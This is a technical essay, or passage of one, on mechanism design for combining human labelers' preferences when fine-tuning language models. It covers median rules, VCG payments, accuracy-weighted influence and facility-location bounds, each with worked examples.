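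The penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model has a similar effect. Suppose brief and long answers start out equally likely and the penalty has strength $\tau=1$, so the trained model gives the brief answer with probability $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the median reported value of brevity. If three labelers value brevity at $-1$, 0.5 and 2 and report honestly, the model gives the brief answer 62% of the time. The middle labeler can raise that to 88% by claiming 2. Claiming more doesn't help, because the third labeler's 2 is then the median. The median therefore still limits the effect of exaggeration, but the middle labeler can move it as far as the next labeler's report.

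Even the choice of axes matters. If a developer records the sum and difference of brevity and caution instead of brevity and caution themselves, a square of possible outcomes becomes a diamond, where an extreme value of one feature limits the range of the other. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, doesn't depend on the direction of the axes. However, *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) finds that it is not even approximately strategyproof in general, and proves only a weaker guarantee for large numbers of users. A box of possible outcomes is plausible for a few named features that a developer can adjust separately, but much less plausible for the thousands of features inside a language model, because there is no reason to expect them to vary independently.

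### What the two guarantees promise

The first guarantee limits the gain from lying. In the paper's first version, Kleine Buening and colleagues state that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no false parameter gains labeler $i$ more than

$$\text{const}\cdot\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \kappa_i=\max_{\pi}\|z_\pi\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}}.$$

Apart from the logarithm, this is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

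The coefficient $\kappa_i$ measures how well labeler $i$'s pairs cover the features that some policy might produce. If the pairs differ only in brevity, they give no information about the labeler's view of caution, and $\kappa_i$ has no upper limit. Labelers can't influence $\kappa_i$, because it depends on the pairs they receive and not on their answers. This guarantee requires coverage of every policy, because a lie might lead to any of them, whereas standard guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset require coverage only of the best policy. A weaker guarantee, that honesty is nearly the best reply when everyone else is honest, requires coverage only of the policy that results from honest reports.

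The constant can be large. It contains the factor

$$2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB},$$

where $L$ is again the longest feature vector and $B$ the longest reward parameter, so $LB$ is the largest possible reward. The factor is about 5 when $LB=1$ and about 150 when $LB=5$, because comparisons barely distinguish strong preferences from stronger ones.

Even if $\kappa_i$ and the constant are both 1 and the logarithm is ignored, each labeler would have to make 1,000 comparisons to bring the limit down to 0.1 with 10 features, and 409,600 with the 4,096 features of Mistral 7B. The annotators in the Community Alignment data made about 57 each. So the guarantee is currently informative only for systems with few features.

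The second guarantee concerns average welfare. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest average welfare. If everyone is honest then, again with probability at least $1-\delta$, the median rule's average welfare falls short of the best by at most

$$c_1\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}\;+\;c_2\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i\|z_{\pi^*}\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The first term is the cost of using a median when the aim is an average, and it shrinks as labelers are added. The second is the cost of estimating the parameters, and it shrinks as each labeler makes more comparisons.

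The factor $k$ in the second term means that doubling the number of labelers requires four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the term from growing. This factor comes from a step in the proof that replaces the true parameters with estimates one labeler at a time and adds up the $k$ errors. The rule may do better than this bound, because if every labeler's value for a feature is off by at most $e$, the median for that feature is also off by at most $e$, however many labelers there are.

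### Pessimism, estimation error and the reasons to lie

The proof of the first guarantee goes through three cases, each with less exact information than the one before.

In the first case, the algorithm receives the exact value of every reported parameter. The rule is then a majority vote on each feature, and honest reporting is optimal.

In the second, it has labeler $i$'s exact parameter but only confidence sets for the others, so pessimism applies. Suppose labeler $i$ wants more of a feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that, whatever the others' parameters are within those sets, a different positive report still counts as the same vote, and a negative report is a vote against labeler $i$'s own interest. Taking the worst case over the sets changes neither point, so on this argument pessimism creates no incentive to lie.

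In the third case the algorithm must also estimate labeler $i$'s parameter, and honesty may no longer be optimal. Suppose three labelers value a feature at 2, $-2$ and 0.1, and each estimate is correct but has a margin of error of 0.3. The plausible medians run from $-0.2$ to 0.4. Because the sign is in doubt, the pessimistic rule sets the feature to 0, and the third labeler gains nothing from it. If the third labeler instead answers as someone with a value of 1 would, the plausible medians run from 0.7 to 1.3, the rule sets the feature to 1, and that labeler gains 0.1.

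The gain is small because a labeler benefits from this lie only on features where the data leave the sign of their preference in doubt, and they barely care about those features. Moving a feature from one end of its range to the other is worth at most 0.2 to someone who values it at 0.1. As the number of comparisons $n$ grows, the margins shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and so does the largest preference whose sign can remain in doubt.

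Labelers who follow this incentive report the true sign of every preference but overstate its size. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the exaggeration is harmless because it makes the algorithm less likely to get a sign wrong. They prove that the welfare guarantee still holds if every labeler uses a weakly dominant strategy, one that never does worse than any alternative, whatever the other labelers do.

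The pessimistic rule also has a built-in default. In the example, the rule set the uncertain feature to 0 because 0 was the middle of its range. If the feature had run from 0 to 1, the rule would have set it to the bottom of its range. As with the worst-off objective, the choice of where to put zero affects the outcome, but here only while the data are inconclusive.

The second case of the proof also has a gap. The argument treats the features one at a time, which is correct if each confidence set is a box, with a separate interval for every feature. But the algorithm uses ellipsoids, which can tie one feature to another.

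Suppose labelers 1 and 3 have the known parameters $(-2,-2)$ and $(3,3)$. Labeler 2's comparisons show that the two entries of labeler 2's parameter add up to about 1, but either entry could lie anywhere between $-0.5$ and 1.5. If labeler 1 is honest, the median of each entry is labeler 2's value. Setting both features to 1 scores about 1 whichever values are right, so the rule chooses this option, and labeler 1 gets $-4$.

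Now suppose labeler 1 reports $(2,-2)$, pretending to like the first feature. The median for that feature becomes 2 no matter what labeler 2 wants. The second median could still be $-0.5$, and a high first median no longer offsets it. The rule therefore leaves the second feature at 0, and labeler 1 gets $-2$. Labeler 1 was going to lose on the first feature anyway, and conceding it kept the second at 0.

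This gain need not shrink as data accumulate. If labeler 2 is nearly indifferent, the same pattern appears on a smaller scale within a smaller ellipsoid, and labeler 1 still gains 2. The first guarantee is supposed to hold for any data from the other labelers, so it fails here. A designer could restore the guarantee by giving each feature its own interval. The rule would then be more cautious, because it would ignore information in the data about combinations of features.

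### Adding labelers can make the result worse

The claim that the rule approaches the best policy as labelers and comparisons increase has a more serious problem. Suppose two thirds of a population value a feature at $-1$ and one third value it at $+9$. The mean is $7/3$, so the best policy sets the feature to 1, which gives an average welfare of $7/3$. The median is $-1$, so the median rule sets the feature to $-1$, which gives an average welfare of $-7/3$.

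Adding labelers makes the median rule less likely to choose correctly. If the developer draws three at random, there is a 26% chance that at least two come from the minority, in which case the rule chooses correctly. With 31 labelers, the chance that most come from the minority is under 3%, and it approaches zero as more are added.

Yet the first term of the welfare guarantee is supposed to vanish as $k$ grows. It rests on a lemma in the first version about $k$ independent draws from a $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian distribution, meaning roughly one in which extreme values are no more common than in a bell curve of width $\sigma$. According to the lemma, the median and the average of the draws differ by at most about

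$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d\log(1/\delta)}{k}}.$$

Every bounded distribution is sub-Gaussian, so the lemma covers the example. But the gap there stays close to $10/3$ for any large $k$.

The proof mishandles small distances. For the median to lie at least $t$ below the mean, at least half of the draws must lie that far below it. That is unlikely if clearly less than half of the population does, which the sub-Gaussian condition ensures when $t$ is large compared with $\sigma$, but not when $t$ is small. In the example, two thirds of the population lie $10/3$ below the mean. A distribution's median is still always within one standard deviation of its mean, a distance that doesn't depend on $k$.

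The correct loss is easy to write down when the parameters are exact and every feature ranges from $-1$ to $1$. If $\bar\theta_j$ is the average value of feature $j$ and $F$ is the set of features on which the average and the median have opposite signs, the rule loses

$$2\sum_{j\in F}|\bar\theta_j|$$

in average welfare. It loses nothing on a feature where the signs agree, however far apart the two numbers are. So the convergence claim does hold if, for every feature, the population's mean and median lie on the same side of zero. A bell curve satisfies this unless it is centered exactly at zero, where the choice makes no difference to average welfare. Devroye, Lattanzi and colleagues (2023) likewise describe the sample median as a natural estimator of the mean for symmetric distributions like the normal.

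In the abstract published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Kleine Buening and colleagues add no such condition and still state that the rule converges to the optimal policy under "appropriate policy coverage assumptions". Coverage determines how accurately the algorithm learns each labeler's parameter, but in the example the rule goes wrong even when the algorithm has every parameter exactly right. They support the rule with proofs and report no experiments, so they don't show how often the mean and the median differ in sign for real preferences.

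### Intense minorities and loud ones

When the signs disagree, the losers are typically a minority with a lot at stake. With honest reports, the same population fares as follows under three rules.

| Rule | Level of the feature | Utility of each majority member | Utility of each minority member | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | −1 | 9 | 2.33 |
| Median | −1 | 1 | −9 | −2.33 |
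| Random dictatorship (expected values) | −0.33 | 0.33 | −3 | −0.78 |

Random dictatorship does better than the median here because it gives the minority a one-in-three chance of winning.

This loss is hard to separate from the rule's main advantage. Suppose the minority's true value were 0.5 and its members reported 9 to get their way. The true mean would be $-0.5$, and the median rule would correctly choose against them. The reports are the same as when the minority's true value is 9, so any rule that relies only on reports must choose the same policy in both cases. A rule that favors the minority when it really has 9 at stake therefore also rewards it for exaggerating when it has only 0.5 at stake.

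How much the median gives up therefore depends on how people would report under averaging. In the example, averaging serves the intense minority only while the majority stays honest. Majority members would all benefit from a negative average, and they can produce one by all claiming values below $-4.5$. If everyone exaggerates fully, averaging becomes a majority vote too. For instance, if reports have to lie between $-9$ and 9 and everyone goes to the limit, the average is $-3$, and the feature ends up at $-1$, just as under the median.

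The form of the limit matters, however. If the developer limits the length of a labeler's whole parameter, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do, someone who claims more on one feature must claim less on others. This gives people a reason to save their largest claims for what they care about most, and averaging can keep some information about intensity that the median discards.

A minority can also lose on many features at once. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues against training on combined preferences, and describes a user who is outvoted on formality, level of detail and communication style and gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. Voting on each feature separately doesn't prevent this, because losing one vote doesn't improve a person's chances in the next.

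Such votes can even leave most people on the losing side on most features. Suppose five people care equally about three features. Two of them want more of all three. The other three each want more of just one feature, a different one for each person, and less of the other two. Every feature then wins by three votes to two, yet three of the five people disagree with two of the three results.

Designers have looked for rules between the mean and the median. One is the trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, and so seems to keep some information about the intensity of preferences. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, show with a model and an experiment that voters keep exaggerating unless the trimming is extremely heavy. Trimming does bring the outcome closer to what the median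 voter wants, but the remaining reports are still strategic, so their size is weak evidence of how much people care.

Another option is to add a fixed number of invented reports before taking the median. With 300 labelers and 121 invented reports at the top of the scale, a feature goes up whenever at least 90 labelers want it to, so the one third who value it at 9 would get their way. Honesty remains optimal because the invented reports don't depend on anyone's answers. But a third who barely cared would also get their way. The designer has to decide in advance which minorities deserve help, and whether to favor those who want more of a feature or those who want less.

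*Truthful Univariate Estimators* studies the related problem of estimating a population's mean when each person wants the estimate to be close to their own value. When the distribution is symmetric, some strategyproof estimators are more accurate than the median, and the paper's main result describes those with the best worst-case performance. A designer who knows something about how preferences are distributed can therefore improve on the median without giving people a reason to lie.

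The median also doesn't account for how reliable people are, which matters when a disagreement has a correct answer. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies a platform that collects workers' judgments over many rounds and whose goal is to do as well as its most accurate worker. Even if everyone is honest, the median's total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because it never gives that worker more weight.

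A developer could instead look for evidence of intensity outside the answers. People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses this to estimate the average reward parameter of a varied population from anonymous comparisons. With enough data, the estimate approaches the true mean, which is $7/3$ in the example and has the right sign. The method would let a developer account for an intense minority that the median ignores, as long as nobody is trying to influence the result, because a labeler who knows that fast answers count for more can easily answer fast.

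## The view that honest reports should be paid for or earn influence

Averaging lets labelers exaggerate without penalty, and the median rule deals with this by ignoring how strongly they claim to feel. Other designers want to keep that information. They would have the developer either charge labelers for the changes they cause in the model or reserve influence for labelers whose past reports turned out to be accurate.

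### Charging for the welfare that others lose

The standard charge in economics is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment. Each participant pays the amount by which their presence lowers everyone else's welfare. In the earlier averaging example, with actions $a$ and $b$, labeler 2 gets $1/2$ from $a$ and nothing from $b$. An honest labeler 1 pays nothing, because the rule picks $a$, which labeler 2 would have chosen alone. If labeler 1 lies to get $b$, they gain $1/4$ but owe $1/2$.

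Sun and colleagues adapt this payment to the fine-tuning service they study. Write $v_j(\pi)$ for the expected reward of each member of group $j$ according to its report, $w_j$ for the group's size and $D(\pi)$ for the penalty on moving away from the initial model. Leaving out group $i$, the provider's objective is

$$G_{-i}(\pi)=\sum_{j\neq i}w_j\,v_j(\pi)-D(\pi).$$

Let $\hat\pi$ be the model that the provider trains for everybody, and $\pi_{-i}$ the model it would train without group $i$. Group $i$ pays

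$$p_i=G_{-i}(\pi_{-i})-G_{-i}(\hat\pi).$$

In the earlier example, two groups share a model that starts out equally likely to give either of two responses, and group 2 honestly reports rewards of 0.5 and 1 for them.

| Group 1's report | Chance of its favorite response | True expected reward | Payment | Reward minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5, the truth | 50% | 0.750 | 0.031 | **0.719** |
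| 1 and 0, exaggerating | 62% | 0.811 | 0.122 | 0.689 |
| 1 and 1, feigning indifference | 38% | 0.689 | 0 | 0.689 |

Exaggerating raises the group's reward by 0.061 and its payment by 0.092. Feigning indifference avoids the payment but reduces the group's reward by more than the payment it avoids.

To see why honesty always does best, write out what the group is left with:

$$w_i v_i(\hat\pi)-p_i=\big[w_i v_i(\hat\pi)+G_{-i}(\hat\pi)\big]-G_{-i}(\pi_{-i}).$$

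The group's report can't affect the last term. If $v_i$ stands for the group's true rewards, the bracket is the provider's own objective, and an honest report makes the provider maximize it. An honest group also never ends up with less than zero, because the provider could have trained $\pi_{-i}$, which would have made the bracket at least as large as the last term.

Sun and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, any other payment that keeps groups honest differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. For example, the provider can offer a fixed discount but can't switch to a flat fee per reported member.

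In practice the provider's reward models are imperfect. Suppose the rewards it uses for group $i$ differ from the reported ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on every response. The group can then gain at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ by misreporting, or $2\varepsilon$ per member, because the error can make a lie look better by $\varepsilon$ and the truth look worse by $\varepsilon$. This bound is not very reassuring, since with $\varepsilon=0.05$ it allows a gain of 0.1 per member, more than the 0.061 gained by exaggerating in the example without payments. Also, $\varepsilon$ is the largest error on any response, including responses unlike those that people compared.

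### Why no payment fits the worst-off objective

The proof works because the objective is a sum. The provider can remove group $i$'s term and charge the group for its effect on the rest, so that the group gains most by maximizing the whole objective. A minimum doesn't split into separate terms this way, and Sun and colleagues note that their payment therefore doesn't apply to MaxMin-RLHF. This rules out one payment formula, but another might still have worked.

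The general test is *cycle monotonicity*, which goes back to the economist Jean-Charles Rochet. Hold everyone else's reports fixed. Let $\pi_t$ be the model that the rule trains when a group reports preferences $t$, and $u_t(\pi)$ the value of a model to a group that really has those preferences. For every list of preferences $t_0,t_1,\dots,t_m$ that ends where it started, the rule must satisfy

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\Big[u_{t_{j+1}}(\pi_{t_{j+1}})-u_{t_{j+1}}(\pi_{t_j})\Big]\ge 0.$$

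If some payment keeps groups honest, each term is at least the difference between the payments for reporting $t_{j+1}$ and $t_j$. Those differences add up to zero around the cycle, so the sum of the terms can't be negative. Conversely, by Rochet's theorem, a suitable payment exists whenever the condition holds.

Sun and colleagues prove this result in an appendix but don't apply it to the worst-off objective. A cycle of two is enough to settle that case. For two sets of preferences $t$ and $t'$, the condition requires that switching from $\pi_t$ to $\pi_{t'}$ be worth at least as much to a group with preferences $t'$ as to one with preferences $t$.

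The first counterexample to the worst-off objective fails this test. When labeler 1 reports $(1,0)$ the rule picks $a$, and when they report $(1/2,0)$ it picks $b$. Switching from $a$ to $b$ is worth $1/4$ to someone whose true parameter is $(1,0)$ but only $1/8$ to someone whose true parameter is $(1/2,0)$. To keep a labeler with the first parameter honest, the developer would have to charge at least $1/4$ more for $b$ than for $a$. To keep a labeler with the second honest, the extra charge could be at most $1/8$, so no payment works for both.

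The same thing happens when every group's highest reward is 1, so it doesn't depend on letting people scale their preferences up and down, which Sun and colleagues forbid. Let group 2's rewards for three responses be 0, 0.8 and 1. If group 1's rewards are 1, 1 and 0.8, the worst-off objective mixes the last two responses equally, and both groups get 0.9. If group 1's rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0.7, the objective always picks the middle response, and both groups get 0.8. Moving from the mixture to the middle response would raise group 1's reward by 0.1 in the first case and by 0.05 in the second, yet the objective picks the middle response only in the second case. A weak enough penalty for moving away from the initial model changes these numbers too little to affect the result.

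So payments can't induce honest reports under the exact worst-off objective. Payments distinguish people by what they would give up for an outcome, but maximizing this objective can mean favoring someone because they get little from any outcome.

A theorem by Kevin Roberts, summarized in *No truthful mechanism can be better than n approximate* (Leucci, Mamageishvili and Penna, 2017), supports the same conclusion. It covers rules that choose among at least three possible outcomes without using chance. If people may value the outcomes in any way at all, payments can make such a rule strategyproof only if it maximizes a weighted sum of their values, with weights fixed in advance. A designer who wants to use payments and still help the worst-off therefore has to ask how closely maximizing a weighted sum can approximate maximizing the minimum.

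### How close a sum can come

For costs, a sum comes within a known factor. Mu'alem and Schapira (2018), in *Setting Lower Bounds on Truthfulness*, consider $n$ people who each bear a cost $c_i(x)\ge 0$ from outcome $x$. Let $\hat x$ be the outcome with the lowest total cost, which VCG payments can implement, and let $x^*$ be the outcome whose largest individual cost is lowest. Then

$$\max_i c_i(\hat x)\;\le\;\sum_i c_i(\hat x)\;\le\;\sum_i c_i(x^*)\;\le\; n\,\max_i c_i(x^*).$$

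The worst-off person's loss is therefore at most $n$ times the largest loss under the min-max outcome. For the five people on a line, the total distance is smallest at 0, where the fifth person is 1 away. The midpoint would reduce the largest distance to 0.5, so the ratio is 2, well below the limit of 5. In other cases the ratio can come close to the limit. If one option gives one of ten people a loss of 10 and the others none, and another gives all ten a loss of 1.01, minimizing the total picks the first option. The ratio is then about 9.9, and the limit is 10.

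Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen studied a scheduling problem in which tasks must be divided among $n$ machines, each owned by someone who privately knows how long every task would take on it. The aim is to finish the last task as early as possible. Giving each task to the fastest machine for it, with VCG payments, takes at most $n$ times as long as the best possible schedule. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no truthful method could improve on this factor.

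Mu'alem and Schapira give a short argument with two machines and three tasks. Each machine has its own task, which takes it 1 hour but would take the other machine 100 hours. Either machine can do the third, shared task in 1 hour. Suppose the method gives the shared task to machine 2. If machine 1's own task then changes to take no time and the shared task to take it slightly over 1 hour, the best schedule gives machine 1 both tasks and finishes in slightly over 1 hour. Every other schedule takes at least 2 hours, so a method that always finishes in less than twice the shortest possible time would have to move the shared task to machine 1. But weak monotonicity (the condition for a cycle of two) forbids this, because machine 1 didn't get the shared task when it could do it faster.

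Progress was slow for more than two machines. When Leucci and colleagues wrote, the best general lower bound was about 2.6, even for very many machines, although several authors had proved a lower bound of $n$ under extra assumptions. Leucci and colleagues showed that $n$ is the best possible factor for the related problems of finding a path and finding a spanning tree in a network whose links belong to different people. George Christodoulou, Elias Koutsoupias and Annamária Kovács proved the scheduling conjecture in 2023.

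These lower bounds also apply to a single shared model if people may have any nonnegative costs. Each possible schedule can be treated as one response, and a rule that works for all costs must work for the costs that arise in scheduling. The bounds are for deterministic methods. For randomized scheduling, Leucci and colleagues cite a method with a factor of $(n+5)/2$, and Mu'alem and Schapira prove that no method can beat $2-1/n$.

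The factor of $n$ is much less useful for the worst-off objective, which concerns utilities. A large cost to one person always shows up in the total, but a utility of zero can disappear in a large sum. Redefining cost as the shortfall from a maximum utility $M$ helps only when nearly perfect outcomes exist. If the best achievable lowest utility is $m^*$, the factor-$n$ result guarantees a lowest utility of

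$$M-n\,(M-m^*).$$

With ten people and $M=1$, this is 0.5 when $m^*=0.95$ and zero when $m^*=0.9$.

No other payment scheme does better in the worst case. Mu'alem and Schapira prove that, when two people divide two items, no truthful deterministic method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the highest achievable minimum utility. Suppose a method guaranteed at least a tenth. Person 1 values the items at 2 and 0.1, and person 2 values them at 4 and 1.01. The method must give the first item to person 1 and the second to person 2, because swapping them would make the minimum utility 0.1 when 1.01 is possible. If person 2's values fall to 0.1 and 0.009, the method must swap the items. Person 2 then gets the first item even though its advantage over the second, for person 2, has fallen from 2.99 to 0.091. This is the same failure of monotonicity as before, and similar numbers rule out any smaller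 fraction.

The theorem is about private items, but its proof also applies to a shared model that always gives one response, again by treating each division of the items as a response. The result does not extend to lotteries over responses, because with nonnegative utilities random dictatorship gives each of $k$ labelers at least $1/k$ of the utility they would get under the worst-off objective, in expectation.

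### Who can afford influence

Even for sums, where payments do work, they may favor richer groups. The proof of honesty assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to everyone. Suppose it is worth $\lambda_i$ times as much to group $i$ because the group has little of it. The group then wants to maximize $w_iv_i-\lambda_i p_i$, which is equivalent to maximizing $w_iv_i/\lambda_i-p_i$. It does best to act as if it cared only $1/\lambda_i$ as much as it does. If all groups can do this, the provider unknowingly maximizes

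$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\lambda_i}\,v_i(\pi)-D(\pi),$$

which gives poorer groups less weight.

If money matters twice as much to group 1 in the example with two responses, the group is left with 0.688 when it reports honestly. If it reports rewards of 1 and 0.75, the model gives the group's favorite response 44% of the time, and the group is left with 0.704. So the payment no longer makes honesty the group's best choice, and the group understates its preferences because it can't easily afford to report them honestly.

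A provider that knows $\lambda_i$ can fix this by dividing the group's payment by $\lambda_i$. But the value has to come from a source like public accounts, because a group that could lower its bill by claiming to be poor would have a new reason to lie. The objection is therefore strongest against selling influence to groups whose finances the provider can't check.

Another serious objection is practical, since computing the payments exactly takes one additional training run for each group, to find the model that the provider would have trained without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can search among intermediate models saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee, because those models depend on the group's report. Or it can train briefly without the group, which keeps the guarantee but may produce a negative payment.

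Charging hospitals that already share the bill for a model is plausible. Charging individual annotators is less plausible because they expect the developer to pay them. A developer could subtract the charge from an annotator's fixed fee without undermining the incentive to report honestly, but it would need a training run for each annotator and a way to express each person's preferences in money.

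### Influence earned by accuracy

Some designers prefer to reward honesty with influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that payments involve "complicated billing issues" and that existing schemes collect preferences only once. In their method, labelers give feedback over $T$ rounds. For each pair of responses, a labeler reports a probability $q$ that the first is better, and the developer averages the reports using the labelers' current weights. It later learns an outcome $y$, which is 1 if the first response was better and 0 if not. Labeler $i$'s weight then changes to

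$$w_i^{t+1}=w_i^t\,\big(1-\alpha\,\ell_i^t\big),$$

where $\ell_i^t$ is the average of $(q-y)^2$ over the round's questions and $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment.

A labeler who believes that the probability is $p$ expects a loss of

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $q=p$. Since the new weight falls in a straight line with the loss, the honest report also gives the highest expected weight. Small changes to the formula can break this. A common method called Hedge multiplies the weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$ instead. With one question left to influence the weight and $\eta=1$, a labeler who believes 80% does best to report about 90%.

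The developer's *regret* is the total squared error of its weighted average minus that of the labeler who turns out to have been most accurate. Hao and Duan prove that regret grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so the average per round goes to zero. Under equal weights it can grow in proportion to $T$, because the developer never learns whom to trust. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) keeps the same update and, with $N$ labelers, gives the bound

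$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

It also allows for mistakes in checking. If the developer gets the outcome wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, a labeler's best report is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, and average regret rises by at most $2\epsilon$. Another version asks only one labeler per round and still has regret of order $\sqrt T$.

The bound takes a long time to become useful. With five labelers and 500 rounds, it allows an average regret of 0.12 per round, while answering 50% to everything would give an error of only 0.25. Both papers suggest weekly rounds, so 500 rounds would take almost ten years. In a simulation of that size, the most accurate worker ended up with over 90% of the weight, but that worker's reports were off by at most 0.1 and everyone else's by at least 0.45.

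The guarantee of honesty in both papers also assumes that labelers try to maximize their own total weight. But people would usually want weight in order to move the model toward their preferences, and someone with that aim has reason to misreport even if it lowers their weight. In the final round, misreporting cannot reduce their future influence, because no rounds follow.

A labeler also loses little weight by lying earlier. With five labelers, 500 rounds and 20 questions per round, the recommended $\alpha$ is about 0.053. A labeler who believes 60% and reports 100% on one question then loses about 0.04% of their weight on average. If the weights are equal, the lie moves the combined answer to that question by 8 percentage points. A labeler who cares about a few questions could exaggerate on those and answer the rest honestly.

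Whether taking the median encourages honest reports depends heavily on what labelers are assumed to want. Hao and Duan assume that labelers want their own report to be the one selected, and find that taking the median does not produce truthful reports because labelers all converge on a common number.

### Accuracy and disagreement about values

Weighting reports by accuracy requires a correct answer to compare them with. In the 2026 paper, workers report things like whether a road is congested, and the platform later checks their reports against detectors in the pavement. The paper notes that generic crowdsourcing lacks this kind of verification. The 2024 version instead proposed to learn the "realized binary preference" from customers' experience with the trained model. Its example used summaries of Reddit posts and randomly generated preferences.

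When customers disagree about values, accuracy here means predicting what customers like. Suppose 60% of them prefer the first response on every question, and the developer checks each question with one randomly chosen customer. A labeler who shares the majority's taste and reports 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.33, while one who shares the minority's taste and reports 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.49. After 500 rounds at the same $\alpha$, the second labeler's expected weight is about 1.3% of the first's, although 40% of customers share the second labeler's taste.

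The minority labeler could keep their weight by reporting 0.6, the share of customers who prefer the first response. That would be the most accurate forecast, but the developer would no longer learn what the minority wants. For questions about values, earned influence can therefore silence the people whom the worst-off objective is supposed to protect. Earned influence suits questions that someone can check independently, such as whether an answer is factually right.

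Payments can also reward honest opinions when nobody can check them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points to peer prediction, a family of methods that set each person's payment by comparing their answer with other people's. The simplest version pays people when their answers match, so someone who knows they hold a minority view earns more by hiding it. More elaborate versions, such as the Bayesian truth serum, can make honest answers earn more even when the opinion is unpopular. But they assume that people care only about the payment. A labeler who also cares about the trained model will still lie whenever the resulting change in the model is worth more to them than the money they lose.

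## When a rule can protect the worst-off and keep reports honest

A rule can sometimes protect the worst-off without giving anyone a reason to lie, even though neither a different form of feedback nor payments kept labelers honest under the exact worst-off objective. For some kinds of preferences, such a rule can achieve the best possible result for the worst-off, and for others it can come within a small factor of that result.

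### One point on a line

The simplest case is the example of five people on a line, where each person wants a single number to be close to their own ideal point. Researchers call this *facility location*, because the number could be the position of a library on a street. In *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) asked how much a designer must give up in this setting to get honest reports without payments.

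If the aim is the lowest total distance, the median achieves it and is also strategyproof. Moving the outcome away from the median in either direction takes it farther from at least half of the people, so no other point has a lower total.

The point that minimizes the largest distance to anyone is the midpoint of the lowest and highest reports, but choosing it rewards exaggeration. The designer can instead use a strategyproof rule whose outcome always lies between those two reports, such as the median. No one is then farther from the outcome than the gap between the two reports. Even the midpoint leaves someone half that gap away, so the largest distance under the strategyproof rule is at most twice the smallest possible.

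No deterministic strategyproof rule has a factor below 2. Two people are enough to prove it.

1. Let the ideal points be 0 and 1, and let $c$ be the point that the rule picks. Suppose $c$ is at least $1/2$. (If it is lower, swap the two people's roles.)
2. Now suppose person 2's ideal point is $c$ instead of 1. The best possible largest distance is $c/2$, so a rule with a factor below 2 must pick a point strictly between 0 and $c$.
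3. Person 2 is then some distance from the outcome. By reporting 1, they can make the rule pick $c$, exactly their ideal point. So the rule is not strategyproof.

A factor of 2 is weaker protection than it may sound, because a dictatorship also achieves it. In the five-person example, the worst-off person has no influence under the median rule.

Still, a factor of 2 is much better than the factor of $n$ that payments achieved for arbitrary costs. This is possible because everyone's cost here equals their distance from the outcome, so people can lie about their ideal point but can't claim that a unit of distance hurts them ten times as much as it hurts others.

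Under the same restriction, payments can keep reports honest while using the exact worst-off rule. Procaccia and Tennenholtz propose that each person pay the distance between the chosen midpoint and the midpoint that the rule would choose without them. In the example, an honest fifth person is 0.5 from the outcome and pays 0.5. If they report 2, they get their ideal point but pay 1, so their distance plus payment is 1 either way. No report can bring this total below the distance between a person's ideal point and the outcome without them, and honesty always achieves that minimum. The scheme requires that a unit of money be worth a unit of distance to everyone.

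### Lotteries that remove the gain from lying

Without payments, chance can lower the factor to $3/2$. Procaccia and Tennenholtz's lottery picks the lowest report with probability $1/4$, the highest with probability $1/4$ and the midpoint with probability $1/2$. If the span is 1, the expected largest distance is

$$\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34,$$

compared with a best possible $1/2$.

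No strategyproof lottery does better. Suppose two people are at 0 and 1. Their expected distances from the outcome add up to at least 1, so one of them, say person 2 at 1, has an expected distance of at least $1/2$. If person 2 instead reports 2, the outcome must still be at least $1/2$ away from 1 on average, or person 2 would gain by lying. But 1 is now the midpoint of the reports, so if both reports were true, the largest distance from the outcome to either person would average at least $1+1/2$, while the best possible is 1.

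In the five-person example, the fifth person's expected distance is 0.5 whether they truthfully report 1 or falsely report 2. The lie moves the midpoint closer to them and the highest report farther away, and the two effects cancel. The lie also doubles the other four people's expected distance, from 0.5 to 1. The lottery removes the gain from lying, but a lie can still harm others and need not leave the liar worse off.

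The cancellation can also fail. If people mind large distances disproportionately and want to minimize their expected squared distance, the fifth person can lower theirs from 0.375 to 0.333 by reporting 4/3. Someone who knew how the coin would land could also gain by exaggerating whenever it would select the midpoint. Brânzei and Procaccia (2014), in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, show that the best factor is again 2 if a rule must ensure that no one can gain by lying, however the coin lands.

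### Choosing from a list

A developer may have to choose among finished models instead of setting a number freely. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games with Candidate Locations* (2020) finds that, in this case, the best factor a deterministic strategyproof rule can achieve is 3, and that no strategyproof lottery can achieve a factor below 2.

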